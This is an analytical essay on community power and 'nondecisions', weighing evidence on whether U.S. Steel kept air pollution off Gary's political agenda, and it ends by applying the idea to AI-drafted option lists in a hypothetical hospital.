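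Dahl could still have been right about who won the decisions he studied. The superintendent may win on schools and the mayor on redevelopment, while both of them, and everyone else with influence, want more factories. Crenson wrote that a city that is "pluralistic in its decision-making can be unified in its non-decision-making". A researcher who listed the winners in such a city would find different winners on different issues, and would have no reason to notice that nobody had raised air pollution as an issue.

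The link between growth and smoke has other possible explanations, though. A town with hardly any industry may talk constantly about attracting some, and ignore air pollution because its air is clean. A city whose mills are closing may also talk about development, while its residents put up with smoke because they fear for their jobs. Economic decline would then explain why the city discusses development but not smoke, without either issue having pushed out the other. A council's limited attention could also explain the link, but not why collective issues make one another more likely.

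The archived data might help a researcher choose among these explanations. Clark lists industrial and economic development, urban renewal, race relations, health and education among the interview topics, and the files also record each city's income and the occupations of its workers. A researcher could add air readings, compare cities with equally dirty air and similar economies, and see whether those preoccupied with growth still neglected the pollution. She could then check whether a preoccupation with schools or race relations had the same effect. If it did, the neglect probably came from a crowded agenda and had little to do with industry.

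## What have later studies of Gary and other matched places found?

The cities in Crenson's survey differed in so many ways that it was hard to isolate the effect of industry's reputation for power. Comparing two problems within one city removes many of those differences. Such a comparison is possible in Gary after 1967, when Richard Hatcher, a Black reformer, was elected mayor. The city's air and water pollution came largely from the same mill, and the same mayor and council faced both, yet the city acted on air pollution and did almost nothing about water pollution.

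Greer draws this contrast in his 1974 article on Gary's water. He wrote about the city's air in *Air Pollution and Corporate Power* (1974), a study of the limits of municipal reform in a Black city.

### One mill, two kinds of pollution

According to Greer, Hatcher's administration tried seriously to control the mill's air pollution but had only moderate success. The city's air pollution board issued an order against the Gary Works. U.S. Steel challenged the order, but the county's Superior Court upheld it in 1971.

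The city took no substantive action on water pollution, although the harm was enormous. Each day the mill's sewers emptied more than 600 million gallons, including about a ton of cyanide, into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan. Not even sludge worms could live in the river. Commercial fishing, once a major business on Gary's beach, had collapsed by the 1940s. Yet Gary's mayor, A. Martin Katz, testified at a 1965 federal conference on Lake Michigan's pollution without mentioning the mill's waste.

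Hatcher made water pollution a public issue in his 1967 campaign by promising a local ordinance and a new agency to enforce it. After he won, nothing came of the promise. His 1971 platform offered an ordinance only "if it seems advisable".

One official, Herschel Bornstein, did try to act after Hatcher appointed him health commissioner in January 1971. He asked the state's Stream Pollution Control Board to test samples from the river. The board refused, saying it tested only drinking water for local health departments. Bornstein then got a search warrant from the city court, took his own samples at the mill and sent them to a private laboratory. The mill's superintendent called the visit a "raid". Neither the state nor the federal government responded to the results, and Hatcher did nothing to increase Bornstein's legal powers. Bornstein resigned, partly because he felt city hall had not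 supported him.

### Why the city left the river alone

Greer gives five reasons for the inaction on water. The mayor did not control the health board or the council, his aides gave the river a low priority, few residents pressed for action, officials knew little about what was happening to the river, and they tacitly feared a fight with U.S. Steel.

Hatcher's weak position in city government only partly explains why he passed no water ordinance. He did not control the Board of Health for his first three years or have a council majority during his first term. But his administration pursued the mill over its smoke under that same council, and he still did not pass a water ordinance after he gained a majority. A mayor's trouble with his council also does not show that a steel company has power over him.

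The low priority and the lack of local pressure had much to do with the waste reaching Chicago's water system and not Gary's. Gary residents who wanted reform concentrated on the smoke. The Attorney General of Illinois sued in January 1972, alleging that the mill was still discharging 104,000 pounds of metal and 35,000 pounds of oil a day. He represented people who drank the water, few of whom depended on the Gary Works for a living. His suit therefore fits both an explanation based on harm and one based on fear.

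Some residents were concerned. According to EPA's *U.S. Files Suit Against U.S. Steel and DuPont in Indiana* (1971), a local citizens' group supplied information for a federal suit over the river that February. But this does not show that the group also pressured city hall. In an earlier essay on Hatcher's administration, Greer argued that a decline in mass political participation encouraged it to rely on bureaucratic methods and federal support.

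The officials' ignorance was partly innocent, since nobody monitored the discharges until the mid-1960s. But by 1971 Bornstein was trying to find out about them, and the state board turned him down. A representative of a major steel company had always sat on that board, and soon after the refusal one of the key officials went to work for another steel company. These ties are suspicious, but they do not prove that the industry was behind the refusal. Bornstein eventually got his test results and nothing happened, so information was not enough by itself.

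Only the tacit fear is clearly a case of anticipated reactions, and it can't by itself explain the contrast between air and water, because officials who worried that U.S. Steel might leave had reason to worry about air rules too. But Greer says they wanted to avoid a controversy with the company if they could. Residents' complaints about air probably made a controversy unavoidable, while hardly anyone in Gary would notice if the city did nothing about water. On this reading, fear of the company keeps a problem off the agenda mainly when few people are demanding action.

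Two other explanations are possible. Reducing the mill's water pollution to legal levels might have cost several hundred million dollars, and officials may have expected U.S. Steel to resist that more strongly than it resisted air controls. Also, Gary already had an air ordinance, passed in 1962, whereas a campaign against water pollution had to begin with a new law and a new agency.

When state and federal authorities did take up the river, U.S. Steel defended itself in ways that Dahl could have recorded. City officials had good reason to expect a long and expensive fight. The company obtained two one-year extensions of a federal deadline and then asked for more. It also appealed against a 1970 state order, which Greer calls the first legal demand that the Gary Works stop polluting. The same court that upheld the city's air order threw out the state's order because the state board had made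 serious mistakes, such as failing to keep a transcript of its hearing. In 1972 a federal court convicted the company, but only over discharges on a single day in 1967, and fined it $5,000.

### Who in Gary minded the pollution?

Greer looked mainly at governments and the company. The historian Andrew Hurley also studied the residents, in an article, *Challenging Corporate Polluters* (1992), and a book, *Environmental Inequalities* (1995). He used union grievance files, newspapers and census data, and interviewed former steelworkers, executives and community members. These sources gave him a much wider view of the city than Crenson could get from eight prominent people.

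According to a 2019 coursework review of Hurley's *Environmental Inequalities*, he found that everyone in Gary in the 1940s put secure jobs ahead of the desire for clean air and water. This supports Crenson's assumption that residents would have preferred cleaner air. It also suggests another reason for their silence, since workers who believed that smoke controls threatened jobs may have kept quiet even if they didn't fear U.S. Steel's anger. But East Chicago's steelworkers had the same reason to worry, and their city still acted before Gary did.

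Gary's government in those years looked for ways to filter polluted lake water. Officials feared that environmental protection and economic progress conflicted, and they did not challenge the companies responsible. The city therefore treated the lake's condition as a technical problem long before it became a political issue. Residents who had tolerable tap water had less reason to ask who was polluting the lake.

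White middle-class residents began to object after the war, as prosperity and government programs helped many of them move to the suburbs. They wanted clean beaches and open spaces. But white residents also wanted to keep Black residents away from some of those places, and when Black residents claimed their right to use the beach at Marquette Park, whites responded with violence. Both groups wanted a pleasant lakefront, but their conflict over who could use it made an alliance against the mill less likely, whatever either group thought of U.S. Steel.

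Exposure to pollution was also uneven. Black and Mexican workers had the least healthy jobs in the mill, but segregation confined most Black residents to the midtown area, which in the 1940s kept them away from the city's worst air. A survey that asked people only about smoke at home would have missed much of these workers' exposure.

Many steelworkers took up pollution as a matter of working conditions. One of Hurley's chapters is titled "Tired of working in pollution and having it follow us home". Workers went on wildcat strikes, without the union's approval, and negotiated for larger crews working shorter shifts around the hot coke ovens. Their union's leaders had a cozy relationship with management and ignored important safety legislation. This exposes a weakness in Crenson's survey, which probably relied on a single labor leader in each city to speak for workers. In a city like Gary,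 such a leader might have known little about complaints from the shop floor or preferred not to mention them.

Pollution, then, could be absent from the council's agenda while people were arguing about it inside the mill. It is uncertain how far this applies to the 1950s, because some of the workers' campaigns came later and the federal safety law that the union leaders neglected dates from 1970.

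After Hatcher's election, residents of different races and classes joined for a time to demand lower emissions from the coke ovens. Hurley attributes the end of their coalition to the Nixon administration's priorities, the Carter administration's preference for jobs over the environment, and U.S. Steel's resistance. Some of the improvement in Gary's air came from shifting pollution to the land, as waste went into dumps in areas where Black and working-class residents lived, a shift that a study measuring only smoke would have missed.

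### A quiet valley in Appalachia

Hurley's history suggests that people may have grievances that do not reach the council. But silence can also mean contentment, and in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) John Gaventa looked for a way to tell contentment from unspoken grievance. He studied the Clear Fork Valley, a poor mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, and asked why people there were so quiet despite glaring inequality. The conference paper *Extending Gaventa* describes how a multinational corporation called the American Association held most of the valley's land and coal.

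Gaventa's book traces the valley's history from the making of a "company valley" through the rise and defeat of union protest between 1929 and 1933, and then covers "issues and non-issues" in local politics and a reform movement inside the miners' union. Changes like these help test whether quiet residents are content or holding back. If they are content, they should have little to say even when a company's hold on them weakens. If they have been holding back, they should speak up when it weakens and go quiet when it tightens again.

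This is the kind of evidence that Lukes looked for in moments when power weakens. Because the people are largely the same before and after, the researcher does not need to find a second valley. But the company's power is rarely the only thing that changes. A union that weakens it also brings organizers, money and a new idea of what a miner deserves, so some protest may come from grievances that the union helped to create. Some of the later silence may come from the memory of a defeat.

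Gaventa concluded that power had let some issues and voices into politics over time and shut others out. At its most extreme, it led people to accept and even defend an unjust situation. James Scott, a scholar of peasant resistance, objected in 1990 that Gaventa's focus on quiescence might have led him to overlook resistance that people hid from both researchers and the powerful. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, called this one of the most useful criticisms of his book.

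The valley's later history gives Scott some support. Two large community organizations grew out of small groups in places that mining companies tightly controlled. Both began with activists' research into who owned the land, and they fought destructive mining and unequal taxation. A researcher who looked only at presidential voting could easily have missed these local campaigns against the coal companies, because Donald Trump won about 80 percent of the 2016 vote in the four counties that contain the valley.

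Coal's later decline provides another test of what people do when an industry loses its power, but a weak one. Gaventa and Schwartzman (2026), in *Power and Just Transitions*, find that new forms of power emerged while old ones remained. Jobs also disappeared, so a change in what residents demand could reflect their poverty as much as their freedom from the coal companies.

In some places where few people complain about pollution, residents have been told that the problem is solved. *Power, quiescence, and pollution* describes Blackwell, Oklahoma, where a closed zinc smelter had contaminated the town with lead, zinc and cadmium. Residents were assured in the mid-1990s that the cleanup had succeeded, but in 2006 they learned that pollution was still coming from the site. Their silence before then is very weak evidence of whether they minded the pollution.

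### New Jersey and Ohio

The closest later counterpart to Crenson's comparison of two cities is Szymanski's (2025) comparison of two states, *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*. Szymanski asks why New Jersey developed a strong system for controlling air pollution after the Second World War while Ohio, once a pioneer, fell behind. New Jersey set up a statewide program in 1954, while Ohio did not create its first state air pollution agency until 1967.

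She chose two states that were alike in many ways that might otherwise explain the difference. Both were among the ten most densely populated states, and the total value of their factory output was very similar. Both border Pennsylvania, where the Donora smog had killed people in 1948. Officials in both feared that strict rules would drive businesses away, so that fear can't easily explain the difference. The match isn't perfect, since Ohio had more metalworking and New Jersey more chemical manufacturing.

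Szymanski attributes the difference between the states to what each had inherited. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, campaigns against coal smoke had left Ohio's big cities with their own smoke inspectors and established relationships with local industry. When air pollution became a wider concern, politicians and businesses kept working through these city agencies despite recognizing their limits. Federal grants to the cities helped entrench the agencies further. Ohio set up a state board only after the federal government threatened to write air standards itself, much as outside pressure had moved Gary to act in 1962.

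New Jersey had few such agencies to protect. About 35 percent of its people lived in cities of more than 100,000 in 1950, compared with 68 percent in Ohio, and by 1948 Newark's smoke bureau was down to two full-time employees. So the legislature could design a state agency almost from scratch.

New Jersey's air pollution controls were weak at first. Business and professional groups put forward the candidates for five of the nine seats on the state's Air Pollution Control Commission, and its 1955 members included employees of a chemical company and an oil company. By 1958 the state had fined no one under the new law. Air pollution was already on the agenda in New Jersey, and companies that produced it were helping to write the rules.

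But the commission was easy to replace, because its members were part-time volunteers with no careers to defend. Candidates for governor criticized its poor record, and in 1967 the state replaced it with a division that had a single full-time head. The state's spending on air pollution rose from little more than $100,000 a year in the early 1960s to $6 million by 1971.

Ohio's older agencies are a good example of the mobilization of bias, because a city smoke bureau can block a state agency decades later even if nobody created it for that purpose. Industry still had influence, since companies had built working relationships with those bureaus and had reason to prefer them. Szymanski shows that institutions can produce a difference between two places where industry is similarly important, but this doesn't show that industrial power did not matter. She also explains the strength of regulation,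 while Crenson wanted to know why the subject did not come up at all. It had come up in Ohio, where cities were regulating smoke throughout.

Her history of New Jersey does include a pair of cities more like Crenson's. In Passaic, with about 54,000 people, residents demanded action, including housewives whose washing was covered in soot, and the city gave its inspectors the power to charge polluters. Paterson, with about 140,000 people and the fifth-worst air in the state, had no comparable demand and gave its inspectors no such power. Szymanski does not say why Paterson's residents were quieter. Finding out would take interviews and archives like those Hurley used in Gary.

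The evidence is more direct in Perth Amboy, another New Jersey city. In 1966 a civic group, the Jaycees, put a display about air and water pollution in the windows of a chain store, and City Commissioner Donald Olson ordered it removed. "This is an industrial town," he said, "and we're not going to shut down just for them."

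## Does the evidence show that industrial power kept the issue down?

Lukes quotes no official in Gary who spoke as bluntly as Olson did in Perth Amboy. The case that U.S. Steel's power kept dirty air off Gary's agenda therefore depends on a comparison with one neighboring city, a survey of 51 cities and an activist's recollection that executives were polite. Lukes nevertheless called Crenson's book "a real theoretical advance" and thought it gave hard evidence of how U.S. Steel, largely through inaction, had prevented people from acting on their interest in not being poisoned.

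Crenson's judgment combines three claims: that something suppressed the issue, that U.S. Steel's position in the city was the cause, and that U.S. Steel exercised power. A reader could agree that people in Gary would have raised the issue under other conditions, but blame the party organization for the fact that they didn't. Another could agree that the city's dependence on one company kept people from raising the issue, but deny that the company did anything that counts as exercising power.

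### What the comparisons can prove

Gary and East Chicago differed in size, company dominance and party strength, so comparing these two cities alone can't show which difference mattered, or rule out chance. If none of these differences had any effect, one city would still have acted before the other, and East Chicago would have been first about half the time. A thirteen-year gap is harder to explain by chance than a one-year gap, but a single energetic council member in East Chicago in 1949 could have produced it.

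The survey helps with this problem, though less than Lukes's main text suggests. In an endnote, he calls Crenson's correlations "rather low". The highest was 0.61, and most were between 0.20 and 0.40. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between cities that it accounts for, which is 4 to 16 percent for most of these relationships and about 37 percent for the strongest. Lukes doesn't say which relationship was the strongest. The correlations near 0.20 fall short of the 0.28 needed for statistical significance.

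Even a correlation of 0.30 would be very uncertain with 51 cities, since its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03, which is almost no correlation, to about 0.53. Lukes concludes in the endnote that Crenson offers "highly plausible hypotheses" that the evidence does not contradict but supports only weakly. This is more cautious than Lukes's praise in the main text, and it is a more accurate assessment of the survey.

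Stronger correlations would not have established the cause. Suppose that in cities where more people live on factory wages, industry tends to have a greater reputation for power (a correlation of 0.6) and smoke tends to get less attention (a correlation of −0.5). Reputation and attention would then have a correlation of 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30, even if industry's reputation had no effect on anyone. That is as large as many of the correlations Crenson found.

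The form of city government might also explain part of the pattern. Lukes cites a 1972 objection by the political scientist Kenneth Newton, who thought that relying on reputations had led Crenson to study the motives of industrialists and politicians and to neglect impersonal explanations, such as that some forms of city government are badly suited to dealing with air pollution. This probably explains little of the difference between Gary and East Chicago, which were subject to the same state laws, but it could explain more of the differences among cities across the country.

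Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that the survey had reduced the cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". He thought a contribution to the debate on community power should show how power works inside a community, and a city's scores for reputation and attention can't do that. The survey can check whether a pattern from two cities turns up elsewhere, but Debnam is right that it can't show why people in those other places kept quiet. Close studies of three or four of them, chosen because industry seemed powerful and nobody discussed the smoke, would have made Crenson's case much stronger.

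### Could Gary have been silent without anyone's power?

Because clean air is a collective good, every resident has a reason to leave the campaigning to someone else. If enough people do, no campaign forms for something nearly all of them want. Political scientists call this a collective action problem.

Suppose, using invented figures, that cleaner air would be worth $50 a year to each of 100,000 residents, or $5 million in all, and would cost the mills $2 million a year. The city as a whole would gain. But if one more volunteer raises the chance of an ordinance by one in a thousand, her expected benefit from volunteering is five cents a year. She may stay home for that reason, without fearing anyone, while a company facing a $2 million bill has a strong reason to follow the issue.

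Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues argue in *Rational choice and community power structures* that both the pluralists and their radical critics misinterpreted power because they ignored this problem. Dowding also warns against the "blame fallacy", his term for assuming that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them from getting what they want. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) criticize Dowding at length but accept this warning, and agree that a researcher has to show that power was present and that it affected the result.

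The difficulty of organizing does not by itself explain why Gary was slower to act than East Chicago, because clean air was a collective good in both. Gary was larger, which may have made each resident's effort seem more pointless. But size did not make organizing impossible, since Ohio's big cities had campaigned against coal smoke decades earlier.

Companies can have a collective action problem too. If a smoke rule would hurt four steelmakers, each may hope that the other three will pay for the fight against it. U.S. Steel had no other company in Gary to leave the fight to. This might help explain why industry was more formidable there and, if so, the company's dominance is part of the explanation, as Crenson said.

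Lukes and Haglund reply to Dowding that powerful people can create collective action problems or make them worse, often without a deliberate strategy. Weak labor laws in the United States, for example, let companies fire workers who try to form a union, which makes joining one riskier. In the South, racist attitudes kept striking white workers from uniting with Black workers against the mining companies. Gary's white and Black residents likewise fought over the beach when they might have joined forces against the mill. U.S. Steel may have gained from that division, but such a gain is not evidence that the company caused it.

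These examples show that power can keep people from organizing, but not that it did so in Gary. The evidence from Gary is better for the later years, when some residents had formed a campaign and met the company's executives. They had solved the problem of organizing, at least among themselves, but still made no progress for several years. Free riding may have kept their group small, but it doesn't explain why the company's refusal to take a position mattered so much to them.

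Hunnicutt and Henderson found that dirty air itself reduces political participation. Their evidence is stronger than a simple correlation because they used differences in pollution caused by the wind, which does not depend on a county's politics. But their finding can't explain why East Chicago acted and Gary did not if the two were equally polluted, as Lukes says. It is a more serious rival explanation for the 51 cities, where pollution varied.

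### Did residents choose the mill over clean air?

Lukes gives three reasons why Crenson's counterfactual is easier to justify in Gary than elsewhere. Hardly anyone would dispute that residents had an interest in not being poisoned. They would very plausibly have chosen clean air if they had had the choice and fuller information. And where industry's power was weaker or absent, similar people did choose clean air, or chose it with less difficulty.

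His proviso that cleaner air must not mean unemployment matters a great deal in a city where, according to Hurley, residents put secure jobs first. If they thought they would lose their jobs because of a smoke ordinance, we can't infer from their dislike of poison what they would have chosen.

Their belief may have been correct. If so, a steelworker who put up with soot in return for wages was not deluded, nor necessarily afraid of anyone. Lukes allows for this when he reprints the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons why people comply with those who dominate them, including that they get enough in return. Lukes calls this a major part of why capitalism and every other economic system survive.

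Crenson's defenders could reply that U.S. Steel set the terms of this bargain, because it decided how many people the mill employed. Lukes and Haglund similarly ask whether investors exercise power when their decisions put strangers out of work. But this explanation differs from Crenson's, because residents who needed the mill would stay quiet even if they were sure the council could defeat the company.

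Gary's residents may have been wrong to think that pollution controls threatened their jobs. The best evidence for this is East Chicago, where the steel industry lasted for decades after the city passed its ordinance. If the residents were wrong, Lukes's defense holds, because he asked what people would have preferred with fuller information. But holding U.S. Steel responsible would still require explaining how the mistake arose. If the company had spread false warnings about closures, it would have used what Lukes calls the power to mislead. He mentions no such warnings in Gary, and residents could have come to fear for their jobs on their own, since they knew who paid their wages.

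Residents could also have been right that a strict ordinance threatened jobs but wrong that a mild one did. A worker who feared that expensive new equipment would close older furnaces still had little reason to oppose a rule that made the mill run its existing equipment more carefully. Fear for jobs can therefore explain why residents did not demand very clean air, but it explains less well why they did not ask for any improvement. If residents did believe that clean air threatened their jobs, this is probably the most that remains of Lukes's defense, and it is enough to make the long silence of Gary's residents puzzling.

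An explanation based on residents' preference for jobs also has to account for the difference between the two cities, since people in East Chicago wanted jobs too. Suppose a smoke ordinance gives any steel company a one-in-fifty chance of leaving. If one company employs all the steelworkers, residents face a one-in-fifty chance of losing every steel job. If four companies each employ a quarter of the steelworkers and decide independently, that chance falls to about one in six million, though the average loss is 2 percent of the jobs in both cities.

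People who fear the collapse of their city more than a series of smaller losses might therefore accept an ordinance in the second city and reject it in the first, even if they wanted clean air equally in both. U.S. Steel's dominance would then explain why the cities differed, although nobody expected the company to punish a critic or win a fight.

### Did the silence create the reputation?

Crenson's informants may have thought industry was powerful partly because air pollution was not an issue. A banker might reason that if the mills can pollute the air without causing an argument, they must run the city. The survey would then show a link between industry's reputation for power and the lack of debate about pollution, even though the lack of debate came first.

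A researcher could reduce this problem by asking the banker only about industry's influence over schools or taxes, because his answer would depend less on what he had noticed about smoke. If people also discussed dirty air less than elsewhere in cities where industry seemed to control the school board, it would be harder to argue that their silence had given industry its reputation for power.

In Gary, U.S. Steel's reputation had other obvious sources, since the company had built the city and employed a large share of its people. The activist's account also suggests that the company's attitude affected what people did, and was not just something informants later used to explain why pollution hadn't become an issue. The reverse explanation is therefore a bigger problem for the survey than for the case study.

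Dowding treats a reputation for power as a resource that an actor can sometimes gain through luck. Lukes and Haglund disagree, arguing that people build their reputations through displays of power, contacts with other powerful people and access to the media. This complicates Crenson's claim that reputation alone kept the issue down. If they are right, U.S. Steel had probably earned its reputation through earlier acts, even if none concerned smoke. A historian could look for such acts in Gary's strikes, elections and tax disputes before 1949. If there were any, Crenson's explanation would still work, but it would depend on events that an observer at the time could have recorded.

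### Was U.S. Steel powerful or lucky?

Even if U.S. Steel's position kept pollution from becoming an issue in Gary, Dowding's theory leaves open whether this was power. He builds on the political philosopher Brian Barry, who defined an actor's "luck" as the probability of getting what it wants without trying, and its "decisiveness" as the increase in that probability when it tries. If there was a 90 percent chance that Gary would pass no smoke ordinance while U.S. Steel did nothing, and a 95 percent chance if the company fought one, then its luck was 0.90 and its decisiveness only 0.05.

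Barry held that an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome, whether or not it is decisive in a single situation. U.S. Steel could therefore have been lucky in a year when nobody wanted an ordinance, and also powerful enough to win if half the city had wanted one.

Dowding adds that some groups are "systematically lucky", because the structure of society regularly gives them what they want without their having to act. He includes capitalists in general, and property developers in places where most residents also favor growth. A steel company in a city that wanted steel jobs would be another plausible example.

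Lukes and Haglund argue that systematic luck is hardly luck, and that calling it luck explains nothing. They also say that Dowding neglects history. What looks like a company's good fortune may be the result of its earlier decisions. U.S. Steel became the dominant employer in Gary because it chose the site and built the city around its mill. However, nothing suggests that it did so to avoid smoke rules. The founding of Gary therefore explains the company's later influence, but does not show that the company meant to use that influence against clean air.

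Part of this dispute is about words, since both sides agree that a company can benefit from its position and that benefiting from something does not prove power over it. The important question is why an ordinance was so unlikely in Gary. U.S. Steel was lucky if officials didn't mind the smoke, but its luck came from its power if they minded and expected the company to retaliate. Dowding recognizes the second possibility when he writes that capitalists have no need to intervene partly because they are lucky, and partly because politicians may hold back "lest businessmen do intervene". That is a case of anticipated reactions, so his theory allows for Crenson's explanation if Gary's officials did fear the company.

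Dowding also proposes testing whether a group can respond when someone challenges its interests, since a group with luck but no power cannot. U.S. Steel's later legal fights over air and water regulation are good evidence that it had the means to resist, but they came after Gary's years of silence on the issue and don't show that the company would have won in 1950.

Lukes returned to the disagreement in 2021, writing that he thinks power is likely to explain what Dowding attributes to luck. He argues that power can work through inaction, in ways that neither the people involved nor observers notice. That may be true, but it makes evidence from particular cases more important, because a city where pollution never becomes an issue would then look much the same whether its leading company is feared, needed or merely lucky.

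### How well does the evidence support each claim?

The evidence best supports the claim that something suppressed the issue, at least once people had begun to campaign. Gary residents asked for an ordinance, failed for several years, and got one after outside governments threatened to step in. The evidence for the earlier years is thinner. Similar people in East Chicago made dirty air an issue in 1949, but that doesn't show how many people in Gary would have risked trouble at the mill to get rid of the soot.

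U.S. Steel's position probably also contributed to the silence. The comparison with East Chicago, the survey, the activist's account and the fears of later officials all support this, and they have different weaknesses. The two cities differed in other ways, but the survey covers many more places. Its correlations are low and can't show motives, but the activist described what happened when people approached the company. He may have misjudged why his campaign failed, but Greer found the fear of driving U.S. Steel away in a different group of people. This evidence doesn't show how large the company's contribution was.

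Some other cause may also have been enough by itself to keep the issue down in Gary. If the city would have stayed quiet anyway because organizing was difficult, U.S. Steel's position might have been enough to silence it without making any difference. But people in East Chicago had the same difficulty and still got an ordinance, which counts against this explanation. Gary's party organization could also have been enough, but the survey gives some reason to doubt it, because strong parties seemed to help the issue where industry had a reputation for power.

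The evidence that U.S. Steel exercised power is weaker, and how much weaker depends on what counts as exercising it. Debnam accepts that a researcher may ask why a community did not do something, but thinks that inaction involves power only if it was intentional. He also objects more broadly that the idea of a nondecision fails to separate covert control from the mobilization of bias. If executives had agreed to sympathize with the activists but commit to nothing, hoping the campaign would fade, they would have been practicing covert control. But the men who nodded sympathetically may have been local managers with no authority to promise anything. Dowding's definition raises the same difficulty because it requires an actor to change other people's incentives deliberately.

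Lukes and Haglund argue that power doesn't require intention, since officials can exercise it by following a routine whose consequences they don't foresee. They also argue that it doesn't require positive action, and give the example of the United States under George W. Bush refusing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. To avoid counting every failure to act as power, they ask whether the actor could feasibly have intervened and whether others could hold it responsible for not doing so. U.S. Steel could easily have told the campaigners where it stood, and as the source of much of the smoke it had a responsibility that a local baker did not. By this standard, there is a fairly good case that the company exercised power during the campaign.

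The case is weaker for the years before anyone complained. Lukes says that calling something an exercise of power, rather than an effect of social structure, assumes that the actor could have behaved differently. U.S. Steel could have cut its smoke or invited the council to regulate it, but it could not so easily have stopped being the employer on which the city depended. If residents kept quiet because they dreaded the collapse of a one-company city, their silence was largely an effect of the structure of Gary's economy, and there may have been little the company's managers could have said to reassure them.

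*On power and responsibility* (2006) argues that structural explanations still leave room for responsibility. On this view, everyone whose actions helped produce a relation of domination has a duty to try to understand and change it, even if no identifiable person is to blame for creating it. U.S. Steel could therefore have had a duty to do something about Gary's dependence without having exercised power in Lukes's sense. In *Three‐Dimensional Power*, Dowding (2006) thinks it matters morally whether people know that they are dominating others. The executives who agreed that the smoke was terrible knew about the harm, but they may not have known that their silence was delaying the ordinance.

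In his later work, Lukes acknowledged that his original essay had concentrated too much on the exercise of power, and he now treats power as a capacity that an actor can have without using. The claim that U.S. Steel had power over Gary is much easier to defend than the claim that it exercised power, because the first requires only that the company could have significantly affected the city's interests if it had chosen to. A council member who knew this had reason to be careful, whatever the executives intended. A historian would need the company's own files from the 1950s to learn what they did intend. Even Debnam would accept a memo telling managers to listen politely and take no position as evidence of intent.

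## How might AI-drafted options keep an issue from arising, and what is the evidence?

People who work from an AI-drafted set of options could overlook a problem because it never occurred to them, even if none of them feared anyone. By contrast, someone in Gary who dropped the idea of a smoke ordinance for fear of U.S. Steel had already thought of it.

### A hospital with long waits

Suppose a hospital wants to shorten waits in its emergency department. A manager asks an AI system for options and gets five: online check-in, text messages that tell patients their place in the queue, a fast lane for minor injuries, a lounge for patients ready to go home, and software that forecasts busy hours. A committee reviews the list, removes the text messages and recommends the fast lane to the board.

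The hospital's own records point to a different problem, night staffing. Waits are longest between midnight and five in the morning, when two nurses do work that four do by day, and the night staff have filed eleven incident reports about it in a year. The committee never discussed hiring night nurses, so the idea never came to a vote.

An item missing from one list is not necessarily a nonissue. The hospital may already be dealing with night staffing elsewhere, such as in negotiations with the nurses' union. The AI system also may not have caused the omission, since a manager who wrote the list herself might have left night staffing out too.

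### How night staffing could drop out

The manager's request may rule out hiring more nurses. If she asks for "ways to improve patient flow without adding to payroll", a system that follows her instructions will not propose it, though she may have been thinking of a budget freeze and not of the night shift. The system also has no access to the incident reports unless she attaches them. A consultant who got the same request might visit the department at three in the morning and come back with a question.

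*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026), a conceptual paper, uses the term "complacency" for the tendency of large language models, which learn to generate text from vast amounts of it, to go along with a user's framing. It suggests measuring this by how often a model accepts a false premise, or corrects a user who hasn't asked for correction. For the hospital, one could attach the incident reports to the manager's request and count how often the system mentions the night shift anyway.

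People may have a good reason to keep their requests short. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) presents a formal model in which users trade the effort of explaining what they want against reliance on the recommendations they get back. A busy manager might sensibly write one line and expect to find something usable among five options. This works if she can recognize a good option, but that ability doesn't help her with an option the AI left out.

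The system may also interpret her words differently than she intends. *Choice via AI* (2026), another work of formal theory, considers an adviser that misunderstands the user's categories and therefore ignores some available choices or recommends one from outside the menu. In its example, someone who wants an economics paper gets one from a political science journal because the AI interprets "economics" more broadly. Similarly, a system that takes "patient flow" to mean the movement of patients might leave out nurses, while one that interprets it broadly might propose night nurses to a manager who only wanted a better waiting room.

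Even an open request may produce mostly familiar answers. Hiring more staff is a common idea, so a system would probably suggest it fairly often. It would be less likely to suggest a remedy for a cause peculiar to this hospital, such as the night nurses having to carry blood samples to a laboratory in another building.

The developer's training may also matter. After a model learns to predict text, its developer usually trains it further to behave in certain ways, such as refusing dangerous requests. A developer that wants to avoid complaints might discourage advice that seems to take sides between managers and staff. The model might then recommend forecasting software over anything a union is arguing about, even though nobody at the developer was thinking about hospitals.

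Finally, the committee may choose from the list and stop looking for other options. Comparing five options can fill a meeting, and a member may assume that the list would have included staffing if it mattered. Anyone who wants a sixth option has to notice that something is missing and argue for it without a prepared paragraph.

Night staffing stays off the agenda only if the draft omits it and the reviewers fail to add it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a manager writing her own list would omit it half the time, and that her colleagues would then fail to add it 60 percent of the time. The chance that it stays off the agenda is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent. If an AI system omits it equally often, but the reviewers trust the AI's list more and fail to add it 90 percent of the time, the chance rises to 45 percent. An AI system can therefore keep issues off the agenda more often even if its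 lists are as good as a person's. But if its lists are better and omit night staffing only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls to 18 percent, even with the less careful review.

### Who takes U.S. Steel's place?

U.S. Steel had an interest in lenient smoke rules and a reputation that people feared. The AI system gains nothing if the hospital ignores the night shift, and nurses don't expect it to punish them for complaining. So unless people fear somebody else, anticipated reactions cannot explain the omission. The result could be a nondecision without an identifiable exercise of power, which would be more like the way Ohio's old smoke bureaus held back a state agency than like U.S. Steel's influence.

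A hospital committee may believe an AI system is thorough, much as people in Gary believed U.S. Steel would win. Either reputation can last because nobody tests it, but testing it is far less risky in the hospital. A committee member who mentions the night shift risks a few minutes of discussion, whereas a council member in Gary might have feared for the city's main employer. A single reminder could therefore be enough to get the committee to discuss the night shift.

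If the manager knows about the incident reports and words her request to avoid them, she plays the company's role. This is covert control, and even Debnam, who insists on intention, should accept it as an exercise of power. If she writes "without adding to payroll" because she expects new posts to anger the finance director, the finance director is in U.S. Steel's position, and the AI draft only makes the result look like neutral analysis. If the phrase came from last year's template, the finance director may be lucky in Dowding's sense, getting what she wants without trying. The manager could still bear some responsibility on Lukes's account, because she could have read the reports.

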